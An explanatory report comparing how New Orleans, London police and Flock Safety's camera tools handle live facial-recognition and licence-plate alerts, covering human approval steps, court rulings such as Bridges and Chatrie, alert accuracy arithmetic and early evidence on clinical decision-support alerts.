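By the end of the NSA's phone-records program, analysts started every search themselves. In New Orleans, by contrast, police adopted a detailed procedure for requesting face searches in October 2022, but within months some officers were receiving matches that nobody had requested. British police also use live alerts, but their rules were written for alerts and place the human decisions at different points in the process.

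### The 2022 procedure in New Orleans

The New Orleans City Council banned police facial recognition in 2020, after officers had used it for years. On July 21, 2022, with violent crime at a level the city had not seen since Hurricane Katrina, the council voted 4-2 to allow some uses again, according to SDM's *New Orleans approves facial recognition after banning the software in 2020*. The New Orleans Police Department's *Use of Facial Recognition for Criminal Investigations* (2022) then set out how an officer could get a search:

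1. An investigator with an image of an unknown person fills in a request form, which counts as a sworn statement. It names the crime and certifies that all other reasonable ways of identifying the person have failed, unless the matter is urgent.
2. The investigator's supervisor approves or refuses the request.
3. The department's Intelligence Unit checks the request against the policy, and a specially trained investigator runs the search.
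4. That investigator compares each candidate with the image by eye, feature by feature. Other trained investigators review any possible match, and a supervisor gives final approval.
5. The requesting investigator receives a report, which includes a notice that the match alone is not enough for an arrest.
6. Within 30 days, the investigator reports whether the search helped. The department collects the names of the officer and supervisor, the crime, the suspect's age, gender and race, and whether a match or an arrest followed.

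At least five people would therefore handle a match before anyone made an arrest. ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs* describes how some searches went through a state intelligence center, where several staff members had to agree on a match independently.

The policy allowed searches in cases of violent crime, sex crime and crime against juveniles. Officers could also run searches to identify victims, the dead and people unable to identify themselves, or to respond to an imminent threat. The policy did not allow searches for minor offenses alone, and it barred the department from using facial recognition "as a surveillance tool".

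All of this assumes that somebody has an image and wants a name. The policy defines facial recognition as a system that finds the closest matches to an uploaded image. With a live alert, police already know who the person is and learn where he is. The policy's closest rule to one on live alerts barred officers from running their body-camera video through facial recognition to find people with open warrants, although they could submit a still of a suspect they had seen commit a crime. Officers were therefore forbidden to check everyone they filmed for warrants, but the private cameras went on to do much the same thing.

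### How matches reached officers' phones

Bryan Lagarde, a former police officer, founded the nonprofit Project NOLA in 2009. Volunteers host its roughly 5,000 cameras on their property. In 2022 he added live facial recognition to some of them, mostly in and around the French Quarter. Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI* reported in May 2025 that Project NOLA has no formal contract with the city and that officers signed up for its alerts individually.

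Lagarde and another supervisor decided whom the cameras would look for. They worked from public appeals by the police and other agencies, but Lagarde also added people on his own initiative. He told a local television reporter that the system scanned only for people with felony warrants, but when an alert sounded during a later interview for Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?*, he said it was for someone his staff had recently seen with a gun and linked to gang activity. A private citizen's suspicion could therefore be enough to put someone on the list.

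Accounts of the list's size differ widely. The ACLU (2025), drawing on The Washington Post's investigation, described tens of thousands of faces from police mugshot databases. Michigan Public reported in December 2025 that about 250 people were on "hot lists". The figures may refer to different dates or different parts of the system.

Set against the department's own procedure, an alert skipped almost every step.

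| What the 2022 policy required | What happened with an alert |
|---|---|
| A sworn form naming the crime | No form, because Project NOLA had already listed the person |
| Other ways of identifying the person had failed | No such condition |
| A supervisor's approval for each search | An officer signed up for the app once |
| A trained police investigator to run the search | The cameras compared every passing face |
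| Review by other investigators and a supervisor | No police review before the match reached an officer's phone |
| A report with a warning about its limits | A notification with a location |
| A record of each request and its result | No police record of the alerts |

The problem in the last row made the others hard to discover. The ACLU says officers rarely mentioned the alerts in their investigative reports, so a defendant or judge might never have learned how police found the suspect.

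The alerts also produced far more information than a search. In *Face value*, Schirm (2025) reports a test in which Lagarde put his own face on the list and walked around the French Quarter with her. The cameras flagged him 74 times in 90 minutes, each time with a place and a time. A single entry on the list thus produced a record of his movements, whereas an approved form under the 2022 policy led to one search.

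### Did the alerts break the city's rules?

Defenders of the arrangement stressed that police had not asked for the alerts. Rafael Goyeneche, of the Metropolitan Crime Commission, a local watchdog group, told Schirm that the ordinance lets police use facial recognition they neither requested nor controlled. Lagarde had designed the system to fit that description, so officers could not search it, steer its cameras or ask him to run it. The district attorney, Jason Williams, compared an alert to a phone call from a neighbor who sees a crime from her window.

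The comparison works for the phone call, since police may act on a tip they did not ask for, but it works less well for the surveillance that comes before it. A neighbor reports something that happens in front of her, whereas the cameras compared everyone who passed with a list, all day, for more than two years. The claim that police never asked is also weak, because officers had installed an app to receive matches and so had requested every later alert once, in advance.

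The ban on surveillance is a bigger problem for the defense than the missing forms. The ban applied regardless of how a use began, and the policy defined surveillance as observing or analyzing the movements, behavior or actions of identifiable people. A stream of locations for a named person seems to fit that definition. The defense's remaining argument is that Project NOLA did the surveillance and the police only received the results. Ryan Calo, a law professor interviewed by Michigan Public, called this kind of arrangement a "shell game" because it can get around the limits that apply when police do the watching themselves.

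*Project Dystopia*, written by Agaro (2025) for the privacy group EPIC, called the alerts a clear violation of the 2022 ordinance. Biometric Update's *Project NOLA's facial recognition push raises legal and civil rights questions* reports that the office of the city's independent police monitor more cautiously raised the concern that the ordinance allowed facial recognition only after an incident and with a supervisor's approval.

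### Arrests and fugitives

At least 34 known arrests followed the alerts between early 2023 and April 2025. Biometric Update's *New Orleans debates real time facial recognition legislation* notes that none appeared in the quarterly reports the ordinance required. At least four of the arrests were for nonviolent offenses, according to SOFX's *New Orleans police criticized for secret use of live facial recognition*, which summarizes The Washington Post's findings.

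The strongest example in favor of live alerts came a month after the police department stopped receiving them. On May 16, 2025, ten inmates escaped from the city's jail. Project NOLA says that the state police, who still received alerts, sent it the escapees' details at 10:35 a.m. Less than ten minutes later, the cameras had found two of them in the French Quarter. Axios credits the alert with one arrest, while Schirm reports that officers quickly caught both men. A search could not have done this because it identifies an unknown person from an image, and police already knew who the escapees were but not where to find them.

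The escape supports a narrower system than the one New Orleans had. A public agency supplied the ten names, and the danger was immediate. None of this applied when Lagarde himself decided to track someone.

Other examples are weaker. Project NOLA's cameras helped officers trace the movements of the man who drove into a crowd on Bourbon Street on New Year's Day 2025, and establish that he had acted alone. Supporters cite this case, but officers used recorded footage after the attack, not a live alert. Lagarde also describes a woman wanted for sex trafficking whom the cameras detected seven times during the pause, before police arrested her by other means. If his account is right, the pause delayed her arrest, but we can't tell from one case how often this happened.

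Schirm counts at least 43 arrests made with the technology's help in roughly the first half of 2025. State and federal agencies probably made some of these, because the police department took no alerts after April. There is no comparable count of false alerts. Biometric Update found that Project NOLA had published no independent audit of how it compiles its lists or verifies matches before sending them, so the public can't tell how many people officers approached by mistake.

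### The pause and the failed ordinance

Anne Kirkpatrick, the police superintendent, stopped the alerts in April 2025, shortly before The Washington Post published its investigation. She had decided they might violate the ordinance and said the department would not resume them until it was "clearly within the law". She also objected to private control of the system, but not to live recognition itself. In June she asked the council to loosen the rules, and she wanted the city to run its own network.

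Two council members, Eugene Green and Oliver Thomas, had proposed an ordinance that would let New Orleans police use live facial recognition. It covered missing persons and 49 actual or attempted crimes, from murder to purse snatching (French, 2025, *New Orleans May Hand Its Police Live Facial Recognition Tech*). A supervisor would have to approve every use, police could not arrest anyone based on a match alone, and the department would report to the council each quarter. Project NOLA could take part only if it signed an agreement and followed the same rules.

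Requiring approval for "every use" is clear enough for a search. With a live system, a use could mean each face the camera scans, each alert, or each person on the list. Approving each scan is impossible, and approving each alert would remove the speed that makes alerts useful.

The New Orleans Police Department's undated draft policy revision, *Facial Recognition and Characteristic Tracking for Criminal Investigations*, drops the ban on surveillance and no longer defines facial recognition by an uploaded image. It also separates identifying someone from locating someone. Police could use facial recognition to locate a person when there is an arrest warrant, to prevent a crime that would cause death or serious injury, to investigate a listed crime, or to find a missing person. A lieutenant or more senior officer would normally have to approve the use in writing. When the need ended, the department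 would remove the person's data from the system, unless the person was still at large and wanted for a listed crime.

This would require approval when a person is added to the watchlist, rather than for each search. One approval would cover every alert about that person, but someone in the department would still need a reason to look for him in particular. This would restore much of the protection the request form gave the person sought, but would do nothing for people who walk past the cameras.

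The ordinance failed over a different concern, a new Louisiana law called Act 399 that made it a crime for local officials to refuse certain requests from federal immigration authorities. The proposal banned use of the system for immigration enforcement, but critics doubted the ban would hold when state law threatened officers with prosecution. Council member JP Morrell said he would vote no for this reason. Green replied that he trusted the police and the city's oversight. Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* reported that Thomas withdrew the proposal later in 2025 after several postponements. His mayoral campaign said the proposal needed more study.

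In December 2025 the pause was still in force, but it covered only the city's police. State police and federal agencies still received Project NOLA's matches in the same streets. Lagarde also said he still sent the city's police "unsolicited" tips when the cameras spotted someone officers were looking for. Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana told Michigan Public that, without a clearer ban or a public system, the city had "defaulted to a private model". It is unclear whether the city has settled the matter since.

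Lagarde thinks that model is more accountable than a government one, because any host who loses trust in him can unplug the camera. That gives hosts a check on where the cameras are, but a poor one on who is being searched for, since hosts such as bar owners do not approve the list and the nonprofit's footage is outside public records law.

### Bridges and the Metropolitan Police policy

English courts have focused on the two choices that Project NOLA made privately: who goes on the watchlist and where the cameras go. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that the force had no clear criteria for either choice when it used live facial recognition, which left too much to individual officers. The European Convention on Human Rights allows interference with private life only "in accordance with the law", and the force's rules were too vague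 to meet that requirement. Fixing this required clearer rules about watchlists and locations, but not permission for each face.

The Metropolitan Police adopted a revised policy on September 11, 2024, and the High Court of Justice's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026) tested it against Bridges. The policy allows live facial recognition for three purposes:

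- at crime hotspots, or places linked to missing persons;
- in protective security operations, such as major events and sites of critical infrastructure;
- where specific intelligence suggests that someone police are seeking will be at a particular place.

If a deployment fits none of these, police cannot use the cameras. The policy sets criteria for who may go on the watchlist and requires senior authorization. Before each deployment, police must assess whether it is proportionate, including whether it might discourage lawful protest. A trained operator monitors the feed, and the system immediately deletes the biometric data of anyone who does not match.

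One of the claimants, Shaun Thompson, is a Black community worker who volunteers with young people affected by street violence. In February 2024 a camera near London Bridge matched him with a picture of his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers stopped him, questioned him and asked him to prove who he was. When he declined to give fingerprints, they threatened him with arrest. The other claimant, Silkie Carlo, directs Big Brother Watch.

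Both argued that the policy left officers free to use the cameras across much of London, wherever there were crowds. The court rejected this argument on April 21, 2026. Police had to identify hotspots from crime data, intelligence and the force's collective experience, which the judges called "a far cry from the 'hunch'" of one officer. The number of people passing was not a criterion, and many busy places would not qualify. The judges said the law requires a policy to constrain discretion enough to prevent arbitrary decisions, but not to remove it entirely.

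The ruling is narrower than a general finding that live facial recognition is lawful. The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or breached the police's duty to consider equality, so the court did not have to decide either point. The court also refused to admit expert reports on the cameras' geographical reach and effectiveness because it considered them irrelevant to whether the rules were clear. Clear rules could still permit cameras in a great many places. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, argues that the challenge was framed so narrowly that it left significant questions unanswered. Starkey (2026), in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*, reports that the claimants were set to appeal.

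Thompson was mistaken for his brother, who was on the list. Approving a deployment in advance cannot prevent this kind of mistake, because a senior officer can approve the purpose, the place and every name without knowing that a listed man's brother will walk past. Only the officers who met Thompson could catch the mistake, and they began by asking him to correct it.

### Arrests in England and Wales

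Facial recognition led to 962 arrests in the year to September 2025, for offenses including rape, domestic abuse and robbery, according to figures from the policing minister, Sarah Jones, reported by the Law Gazette. The Home Office has since published results from Croydon, in south London, where the Metropolitan Police tried fixed cameras in place of vans between October 2025 and March 2026. The pilot led to 173 arrests. Overall crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the previous year, and offenses linked to violence against women and girls fell by 21%. The arrests are good evidence that the cameras find wanted people, but it is harder to credit the cameras with the drop in crime because the figures don't include a comparison with similar areas without them.

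At the Notting Hill Carnival in 2026, police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching court orders or the duty to keep police informed of their details. The other 79 were correctly matched to the police list but were not arrested. Those stops may still have been successful if the list was meant for checking on people under legal restrictions, but not if it was meant for catching wanted people.

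The government did not give the number of false alerts with these results. An arrest total leaves out people in Thompson's position. Their expected number depends on how many faces the cameras scan and how few of those faces belong to people on the list.

### The planned law

The Home Office's consultation asked whether some uses of the technology should need approval from a senior officer or an independent body, according to techUK's *Home Office launches consultation on legal framework for police use*. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published on November 4, promises a law with specific powers and duties for those authorized to use the technology. The accompanying announcement does not specify which approvals would come from senior officers and which from outside the police.

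It does limit live use to areas where police believe that wanted people could be present. This would be stricter than the Metropolitan Police's hotspot rule if the law requires specific intelligence about a person, but almost any busy street would qualify if it is enough that wanted people "could" be there. The carnival deployment raises another difficulty, because a registered sex offender who is obeying the rules is not wanted.

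A new independent watchdog would monitor compliance, and in extreme cases it could seek a court injunction to stop a force that breaks the rules from using the technology. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, had wanted prior approval of deployments as well as this power to intervene. Webster (2026), in *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation*, proposed that an independent regulator should authorize high-risk uses in advance and that human judgment should remain "authoritative" over the software's output.

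Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the government's plans on November 17 but noted gaps in them. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks how the law will measure necessity and proportionality, who will judge whether each application is acceptable, and which safeguards Parliament will write into the law rather than leave to a code of practice. He expects the answers in the Police Reform Bill. The choice between law and code matters because ministers can usually change a code more easily than an act.

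Civil liberties groups want the approval to come from outside the police. In its consultation response, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), Liberty says live recognition should be banned by default, as under the EU's AI Act, and allowed only for a serious need and with independent authorization. JUSTICE, a law reform organization, asks for reasonable suspicion tied to each deployment's location and watchlist. This would adapt an old safeguard to live alerts, since police could not have grounds to suspect every passer-by but could be required to show grounds for choosing the location and the names on the list. Privacy groups quoted in TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws after criticism* object to the scanning itself and call the cameras "an indiscriminate tool". Better approval of the list would not satisfy them, because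 the cameras would still scan everyone else.

In his response, Webster also warned that if strict rules applied only to police, other organizations could run less reliable systems and pass on the results, a problem similar to the one in New Orleans. British police own few of the cameras that film public spaces, and they get footage from councils, shops and households. The government now plans to cover other public bodies under the same law and write a separate code for businesses, though Webster has asked how it will be enforced.

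### Which decisions each system left to people

In both cities, people decided where to put the cameras, whom to look for and what to do after a match, but nobody decided to scan a particular passer-by. In London, the Metropolitan Police make all three decisions under a published policy, and a senior officer can refuse a deployment. Because the force had set criteria, a court could examine them. In New Orleans, property owners decided where to put the cameras, Lagarde largely decided whom to look for, and the city's officers decided only what to do after a match, and the city council could not count the arrests.

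London's arrangement still requires less human review of each case than the New Orleans search procedure did. Under that procedure, trained investigators and a supervisor had time to compare two faces because the suspect was not present. An officer who receives a live alert may have only moments to compare them before the person walks away.

Both the 2022 New Orleans policy and its draft replacement say that a match can count toward reasonable suspicion alongside other evidence but does not justify a stop by itself. An investigator with a search result could look for that other evidence before a stop, but an officer who gets a phone alert often has none, and the alert is mainly useful for stopping the person immediately.

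## Can an alert supply the suspicion police need before they act?

To stop someone briefly, US police need reasonable suspicion, meaning specific grounds they can explain. For an arrest or a search warrant, they need probable cause, a higher standard. Both standards are based on the assumption that an officer notices something, comes to suspect a person and then investigates. An alert can reverse this order, because the officer may first hear of a person from the software and must then decide whether the alert is reason enough to stop them.

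The answer depends partly on whether anyone had a reason to look for the person or car before the alert. Police have a reason to look for a stolen car, but may have none to look for a car that software picks out because of where it has traveled.

### Flock's alerts and pattern searches

Flock's basic alert uses a watchlist of license plates called a hot list. The list draws on the National Crime Information Center (NCIC), the FBI's database of stolen vehicles and wanted people, and customers can add their own plates (Flock Safety, 2023). Flock Safety's *Flock LPR Alert Leads to Arrest of Attempted Murder Suspect* (2026) describes a man accused of stabbing someone in Bangor, Maine, and driving off in the victim's SUV. Two days later, a camera nearly 300 miles away in Guilderland, New York, read the plate, and police soon arrested him. Police already knew about the crime and the stolen car,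 and the alert gave them the car's location.

Some hot list entries have much less justification. A business can list a plate to know when that car enters its property. Police agencies choose NCIC categories from a menu, and *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* points out that one option is "Immigration Violator". An officer who receives an alert relies on someone else's reason for looking for the car, and that reason may be good or bad.

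In February 2025, Flock Safety (2025) announced Multi-State Insights, which alerts police when "suspect vehicles" have appeared in several states within 30 days. The company associates this pattern with trafficking and organized retail theft. The phrase "suspect vehicles" could mean vehicles that police already suspect or vehicles that become suspect because of their travel. Writing for the ACLU, Stanley (2025) reads it the second way in *Surveillance Company Flock Now Using AI to Report Us to Police* and argues that Flock has begun to generate suspicion as well as help police investigate it. Innocent journeys can easily fit the pattern, since sales representatives and people who live near a state border often cross state lines.

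Flock also lets police search by description. Its FreeForm tool began as a plain-language search for vehicles, such as a white pickup with a ladder in the back, and Flock Safety's *Flock LPR* now advertises "proactive and reactive search and alerts". TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered* summarizes WIRED's findings about an "AI-powered watch list". An officer marks part of a city, and video cameras monitor it until someone who fits a description appears. One example was "person wearing scrubs", which could match hundreds of people near a hospital. The software blocks some search terms, including terms about race, ethnicity and religion.

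OS Investigate, which WIRED reported on in August 2026, is the tool that depends least on an existing suspect. The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people* explains that the reporters reconstructed it from files exposed through Flock's login pages. Gizmodo's *Flock’s New AI Tool Does Much More Than Track License Plates* reports that the tool comes with 69 prewritten prompts, which officers can edit. Of the prompts WIRED examined, 19 search for patterns, and 14 need no plate, name or physical description. An officer enters a place, a period and a behavior, and the tool returns the vehicles or people that fit.

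One prompt finds vehicles that visited three or more shops in three days. Another looks for likely witnesses by listing the vehicles seen most often in a neighborhood over two weeks. A third maps the homes of people whom police have arrested more than twice in two years and requests a detailed "workup" on three of those people. The tool can link a license plate to names, addresses and relatives.

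| Tool | What police supply | What they receive | How a use starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot list | A plate | An alert when a camera reads it | Push |
| Multi-State Insights | No particular plate, on Stanley's reading | An alert about a vehicle seen in several states | Push |
| FreeForm search | A description | Matching images | Query |
| AI-powered watch list | An area and a description | An alert when someone fits | Push |
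| OS Investigate | A place, a period and a behavior | Vehicles or people that fit | Query |

Requiring a person to start each use doesn't ensure that suspicion comes before the search. OS Investigate is query-driven, because an officer submits each prompt, but it can flag someone nobody had suspected. Suspicion more often comes first with hot-list alerts, which are push-driven but usually concern a car that someone had a reason to list.

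Flock told WIRED that it is still developing OS Investigate with a small group of police agencies and that its capabilities may change. It said the tool is separate from its plate readers, and it did not dispute the features. The exposed files did not include the model's instructions or the checks on Flock's servers, so the working tool may block some of these requests. Engadget's *Flock is testing a new AI tool that tracks and identifies people* quotes a security researcher, known as Buchodi, who thought the tool could flag many innocent activities and still be quite useful to investigators. Both can be true, as a numerical example can show.

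### How often an alert is right

The share of alerts that are correct is called the positive predictive value. It depends on three quantities:

- the **base rate** (*b*), the share of people scanned who really are what the system is looking for;
- the **detection rate** (*d*), the share of those people for whom it sends an alert;
- the **false-alert rate** (*f*), the share of everyone else for whom it sends one anyway.

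Positive predictive value = (*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Suppose a camera scans 100,000 people, 20 of whom are wanted. It detects 90% of wanted people and sends a false alert for one in every 1,000 other people. It correctly flags about 18 people and wrongly flags about 100, so about 15% of its alerts (18 of 118) are right.

The share of correct alerts is this low because there are almost 5,000 innocent passers-by for each wanted one. Even if the system wrongly flags only one innocent person in 1,000, false alerts outnumber correct ones. That error rate is the share of innocent people who are flagged, but an officer holding an alert needs to know the share of alerts that are about innocent people. If the false-alert rate falls to one in 10,000, the same crowd produces about 10 false alerts, and 64% of all alerts are right.

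Officers might instead use the original, less accurate system on one man when other evidence gives an even chance that he is the person they want. A match would raise that probability to about 99.9%. If the chance beforehand were only 1%, a match would raise it to 90%. In each case a match multiplies the odds by 900, the detection rate divided by the false-alert rate. For a random passer-by, the odds start at about one to 5,000, so a match raises them to less than one to five.

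Having a reason to suspect someone before looking therefore makes a match more reliable, as well as protecting privacy. But that reason has to be independent of the match. If officers suspected the man only because he looked like the wanted photograph, a face match adds little evidence. The average false-alert rate can also misstate the risk for a particular person. Shaun Thompson, whom a London camera matched with his brother, was probably much more likely than a stranger to set off that alert.

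A single query against a large database has the same problem. If a search of the 16.5 million faces in the UK's Police National Database wrongly matched one record in a million, it would return 16 or 17 wrong candidates and at most one correct one, so each would have about a 6% chance of being the right person. Police would have a crime and an image, but no earlier reason to suspect anyone on the list. They would need other evidence, such as where each candidate was at the time.

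Flock's chief executive argues that its plate alerts are far more accurate than these examples. *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (Langley, 2026) gives a rate of fewer than nine "human-reported errors" per million alerts. Plate alerts have an advantage over face matches because a misread plate causes a false alert only if the wrong number is also on the list. Flock says it also checks the issuing state and holds back uncertain reads. But the rate counts only the errors that people reported, and an officer who sees that the plates differ and drives on may never report the mismatch.

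The number of reads also matters. Flock Safety's *National LPR Network* page reports more than 20 billion a month. One false alert per million reads, a rate chosen only for illustration, would mean 20,000 false alerts a month, roughly the number of stolen cars Langley says the network detected in July 2026.

An alert based on a pattern can be wrong even when the cameras read every plate correctly. Suppose thieves use ten of the 50,000 cars in a shopping district. If a search for cars that visited several shops finds all ten, along with 5% of the others, it flags about 2,500 innocent drivers, and only 0.4% of the results are right. An investigator with a partial plate or a description could use the list to narrow a search, but an officer who stopped cars based on the list alone would almost always stop the wrong person.

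### Denise Green and Charles Glover

On the night of March 30, 2009, a plate reader on a San Francisco police car misread Denise Green's license plate, 5SOW350, as 5SOW750, the number of a stolen vehicle. The photograph was too blurry to check, and the officers in the car already had a suspect in custody, so they radioed the alert to other officers.

The dispatcher confirmed that 5SOW750 was wanted and said it belonged to a gray GMC truck. Green was driving a burgundy Lexus. Another officer, Sergeant Ja Han Kim, saw that the first three characters of her plate matched. He stopped right behind her at a red light but never read the whole plate. At least four officers then stopped her at gunpoint. Kim handcuffed her on her knees, and by her account the stop lasted up to 20 minutes. He admitted that he would have had no reasonable suspicion if he had read the full plate.

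San Francisco police trained officers to read the plate themselves and confirm that the number was wanted before making a stop. Judge Sessions (2014), in *Denise Green v. City and County of San Francisco*, wrote for a federal appeals court that an unconfirmed plate alert does not by itself create reasonable suspicion. The city did not contest this point, so the court did not have to resolve it. The court reversed a ruling in the city's favor and left a jury to decide whether Kim, the officer who made the stop, had acted reasonably.

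Checking that a plate is wanted and checking that it matches the car detect different errors. The dispatcher correctly confirmed that 5SOW750 was wanted, which made the mistake more convincing, but nobody had compared that number with the car. Kim assumed that the officers who radioed the alert had done so, and the department had no policy on who was responsible for comparing them. US police may generally rely on information from colleagues if doing so is reasonable, but as Sessions pointed out, the first officer had never said he had checked. A rule that a human must review each alert can fail in this way whenever more than one person handles the alert.

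Langley's account of how police should use Flock is consistent with the case. He calls an alert "a lead, not a conclusion" and says an officer must confirm the plate before acting.

Even a confirmed plate identifies only the car, not its driver. In *Kansas v. Glover* (2020), a sheriff's deputy ran a pickup truck's plate and learned that its owner, Charles Glover, had a revoked license. The deputy stopped the truck without seeing who was driving, and it was Glover. The Supreme Court upheld the stop 8–1 because it was reasonable to infer that the owner was driving. The inference would fail if the officer knew something that contradicted it, for instance that the owner was in his sixties and the driver looked much younger. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, objecting that the Court had let a general assumption replace an officer's own assessment.

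The deputy had queried the plate himself, but he could have drawn the same inference from a camera alert. *Glover* therefore gives some support to stops based on confirmed plate alerts, at least where the record concerns the owner and the offense is the act of driving. It gives much less support to a stop based on a pattern. The deputy could explain his suspicion briefly, because the owner was not allowed to drive and owners usually drive their own cars. A car's appearance in three states doesn't point to any particular offense.

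### Chatrie and searches without a suspect

*Green* and *Glover* concern the stop. Whether police may look through the data at all is a separate question, which the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) partly answers for phone locations. In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000, and police could not identify him. They obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data about phones that were inside a boundary at a certain time. This one gave police data from Google in three steps:

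1. Google provided anonymous location records for all 19 users found within 150 meters of the credit union during the hour around the robbery.
2. Police chose nine of them, and Google provided two hours of their movements, including movements outside the boundary.
3. Police chose three of the nine, and Google identified them. One was Okello Chatrie.

On June 29, 2026, the Court held that obtaining such records is a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches. It didn't matter that the records covered only two hours or that they came from a company. The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid and sent that question back to the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia.

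A valid warrant needs probable cause and a particular description of what police may search. Police had no suspect when they applied for this one. If the robber was carrying one of the 19 phones, each user had on average about a 5% chance of being him. Chatrie compares the first step to a general warrant, the kind of open-ended search the Fourth Amendment was meant to prevent. The government replies that police needed probable cause to believe that Google's records held evidence of the robbery, not probable cause for each user. On the government's view, a larger database is easier to justify searching because it is more likely to contain the evidence, even though the search exposes more innocent people. A strict requirement to describe the search narrowly would limit that effect.

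Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Sotomayor, would have ruled the second and third steps unlawful. The warrant said only that officers would "attempt" to narrow the list, without giving criteria. Officers first asked for further data on all 19 users and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. Even the data for the shorter list showed trips to homes, a school and a hospital. A magistrate had approved the process once, at the start, and had no part in choosing which users police would examine more closely.

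State courts have begun to answer the question the Court left open. In May 2026 the Minnesota Supreme Court held that geofence warrants can be valid under the state constitution but rejected one that let police expand the search at their own discretion, according to Law360's *Minn. High Court Finds Geofence Warrant Violated State Constitution, Remands* (2026). NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) notes that *Chatrie* may also affect other warrants to search a large database for a suspect, such as warrants for Google's records of who entered certain search terms.

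It is unclear how far the ruling applies to Flock's cameras. The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned partly that phones go with their owners into homes and doctors' offices, and it distinguished an older case about following a car on public roads. Plate readers mostly record cars on public roads. But the Court was also concerned that phone records cover everyone and let police reconstruct past movements, and a national network of plate readers shares both features to some extent. This concern applies more strongly to a tool that compiles weeks of someone's travel than to an alert that a stolen car has just gone by.

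### Should a machine's suspicion count?

US courts have never set a percentage for reasonable suspicion. In *Glover* the Supreme Court repeated that the standard requires considerably less than a 51% chance of being right. An alert with a 15% chance of being right might therefore be enough if probability were all that mattered.

Michael Rich, a law professor, argued in *Machine Learning, Automated Suspicion Algorithms, and the Fourth Amendment* (2016) that a prediction should not be enough by itself to establish suspicion. An informant or a database gives an officer facts, and the officer or a judge decides whether they amount to suspicion. A program trained to pick out likely criminals makes that decision itself, using only the data it has. The law requires police to weigh all the circumstances, so Rich would let a prediction count as one factor alongside what officers learn for themselves.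 An officer might see that a car flagged for its route belongs to a delivery driver. But live alerts leave little time for this. An officer who adds only that the driver "seemed nervous" has met the requirement on paper, even though nearly all the suspicion came from the software.

Kiel Brennan-Marquez, also a law professor, objects even to accurate predictions if nobody can explain them. In "Plausible Cause" (2017), he argues that the facts must support a plausible account of wrongdoing, because a judge cannot otherwise examine the reasons for an intrusion. Suppose software could usually identify which houses contained drugs, but could not explain its choices. A judge could assess only its track record, and could not tell whether the software had relied on something the law should not allow, such as the residents' religion.

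In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the Supreme Court held that a trained dog's alert can provide probable cause to search a vehicle if the dog has performed reliably in controlled tests. The dog cannot explain its alert, so the ruling weakens the claim that the law always requires an explanation. But people know roughly why the dog reacts, since it has learned to smell drugs, and its handler often uses it on a car that police have already stopped. When software flags a car based on a travel pattern it has learned, the reason for the alert may be unknown, and the software may have searched millions of cars.

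The best argument for machine alerts is that officers' own suspicions are often poor. In *Precinct or Prejudice?* (2016), Sharad Goel, Justin Rao and Ravi Shroff used New York City's stop-and-frisk records to estimate how likely officers were to find a weapon each time they stopped someone on suspicion of carrying one illegally. The chance was below 1% in more than 40% of these stops, which disproportionately involved Black and Hispanic people. Officers could have found most of the weapons and reduced the racial disparities by making only the 6% of stops with the highest estimated chances.

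This is good evidence that a measured prediction can be fairer than a hunch. But the researchers' model ranked people whom officers had already chosen to stop, so the result doesn't show that software can pick suspects out of a crowd. The outcome was also unusually clear, since an officer either finds a weapon or doesn't. Stanley warns that an algorithm trained on past criminal histories could treat living in a heavily policed neighborhood as suspicious. Arrests that followed its alerts might then seem to prove it right.

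Jane Bambauer's *Hassle* (2015) adds the chance that an innocent person gets stopped or searched, which the positive predictive value doesn't measure. In the example of 100,000 passers-by, that chance is about one in 1,000 for each walk past the camera if police stop everyone who sets off an alert. Someone who walked past on 250 working days in a year would have about a 22% chance of at least one false alert, if errors occurred at random. An officer acting on hunches may be wrong more often, but can stop only a limited number of people in a shift.

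To judge a pattern tool by either measure, police need to know what happened after every alert, including those that led nowhere. They could find out by running a trial in which the tool's alerts are not sent to patrol officers, and later checking how many of the people it flagged had any connection to the crime. The trial would still scan everyone's movements, but nobody would be stopped because of an untested prediction.

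## Do unrequested alerts help clinicians decide, or wear them out?

Medical researchers have run many trials of clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians advice or warnings about a particular patient. In these trials, the software warns clinicians about some patients but not others. A query-driven tool gives advice when a doctor opens it and asks. A push-driven tool acts unasked, for example by showing a warning while the doctor is typing a prescription or sending a message about a patient the doctor wasn't thinking about.

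The main argument for alerts is that clinicians can't ask about a problem they haven't noticed. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinician in Nairobi, Kenya, named Njeri, who heard a whoosh in an infant's chest. She said she would have missed it "on any other day" and credited AI Consult, a tool that checks her work as she goes. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. One case cannot show how often this happens, or how many useless warnings clinicians see for each useful one.

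### Automatic advice in early and later trials

The best-known evidence for alerts is more than 20 years old. *Improving clinical practice using clinical decision support systems* (Kawamoto, Houlihan and Balas, 2005) reviewed 70 randomized trials published up to 2003, which involved about 6,000 clinicians. Systems that gave advice automatically improved clinical practice in 75% of cases, while systems that clinicians had to seek out never did. The reviewers attributed the difference to effort, since a busy clinician is more likely to use advice that is already on the screen.

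The 75% figure is an association. Each trial was randomized, but the comparison between the two kinds of system was not, so trials of automatic systems may also have differed in other ways, such as the hospital, the illness or the quality of the advice.

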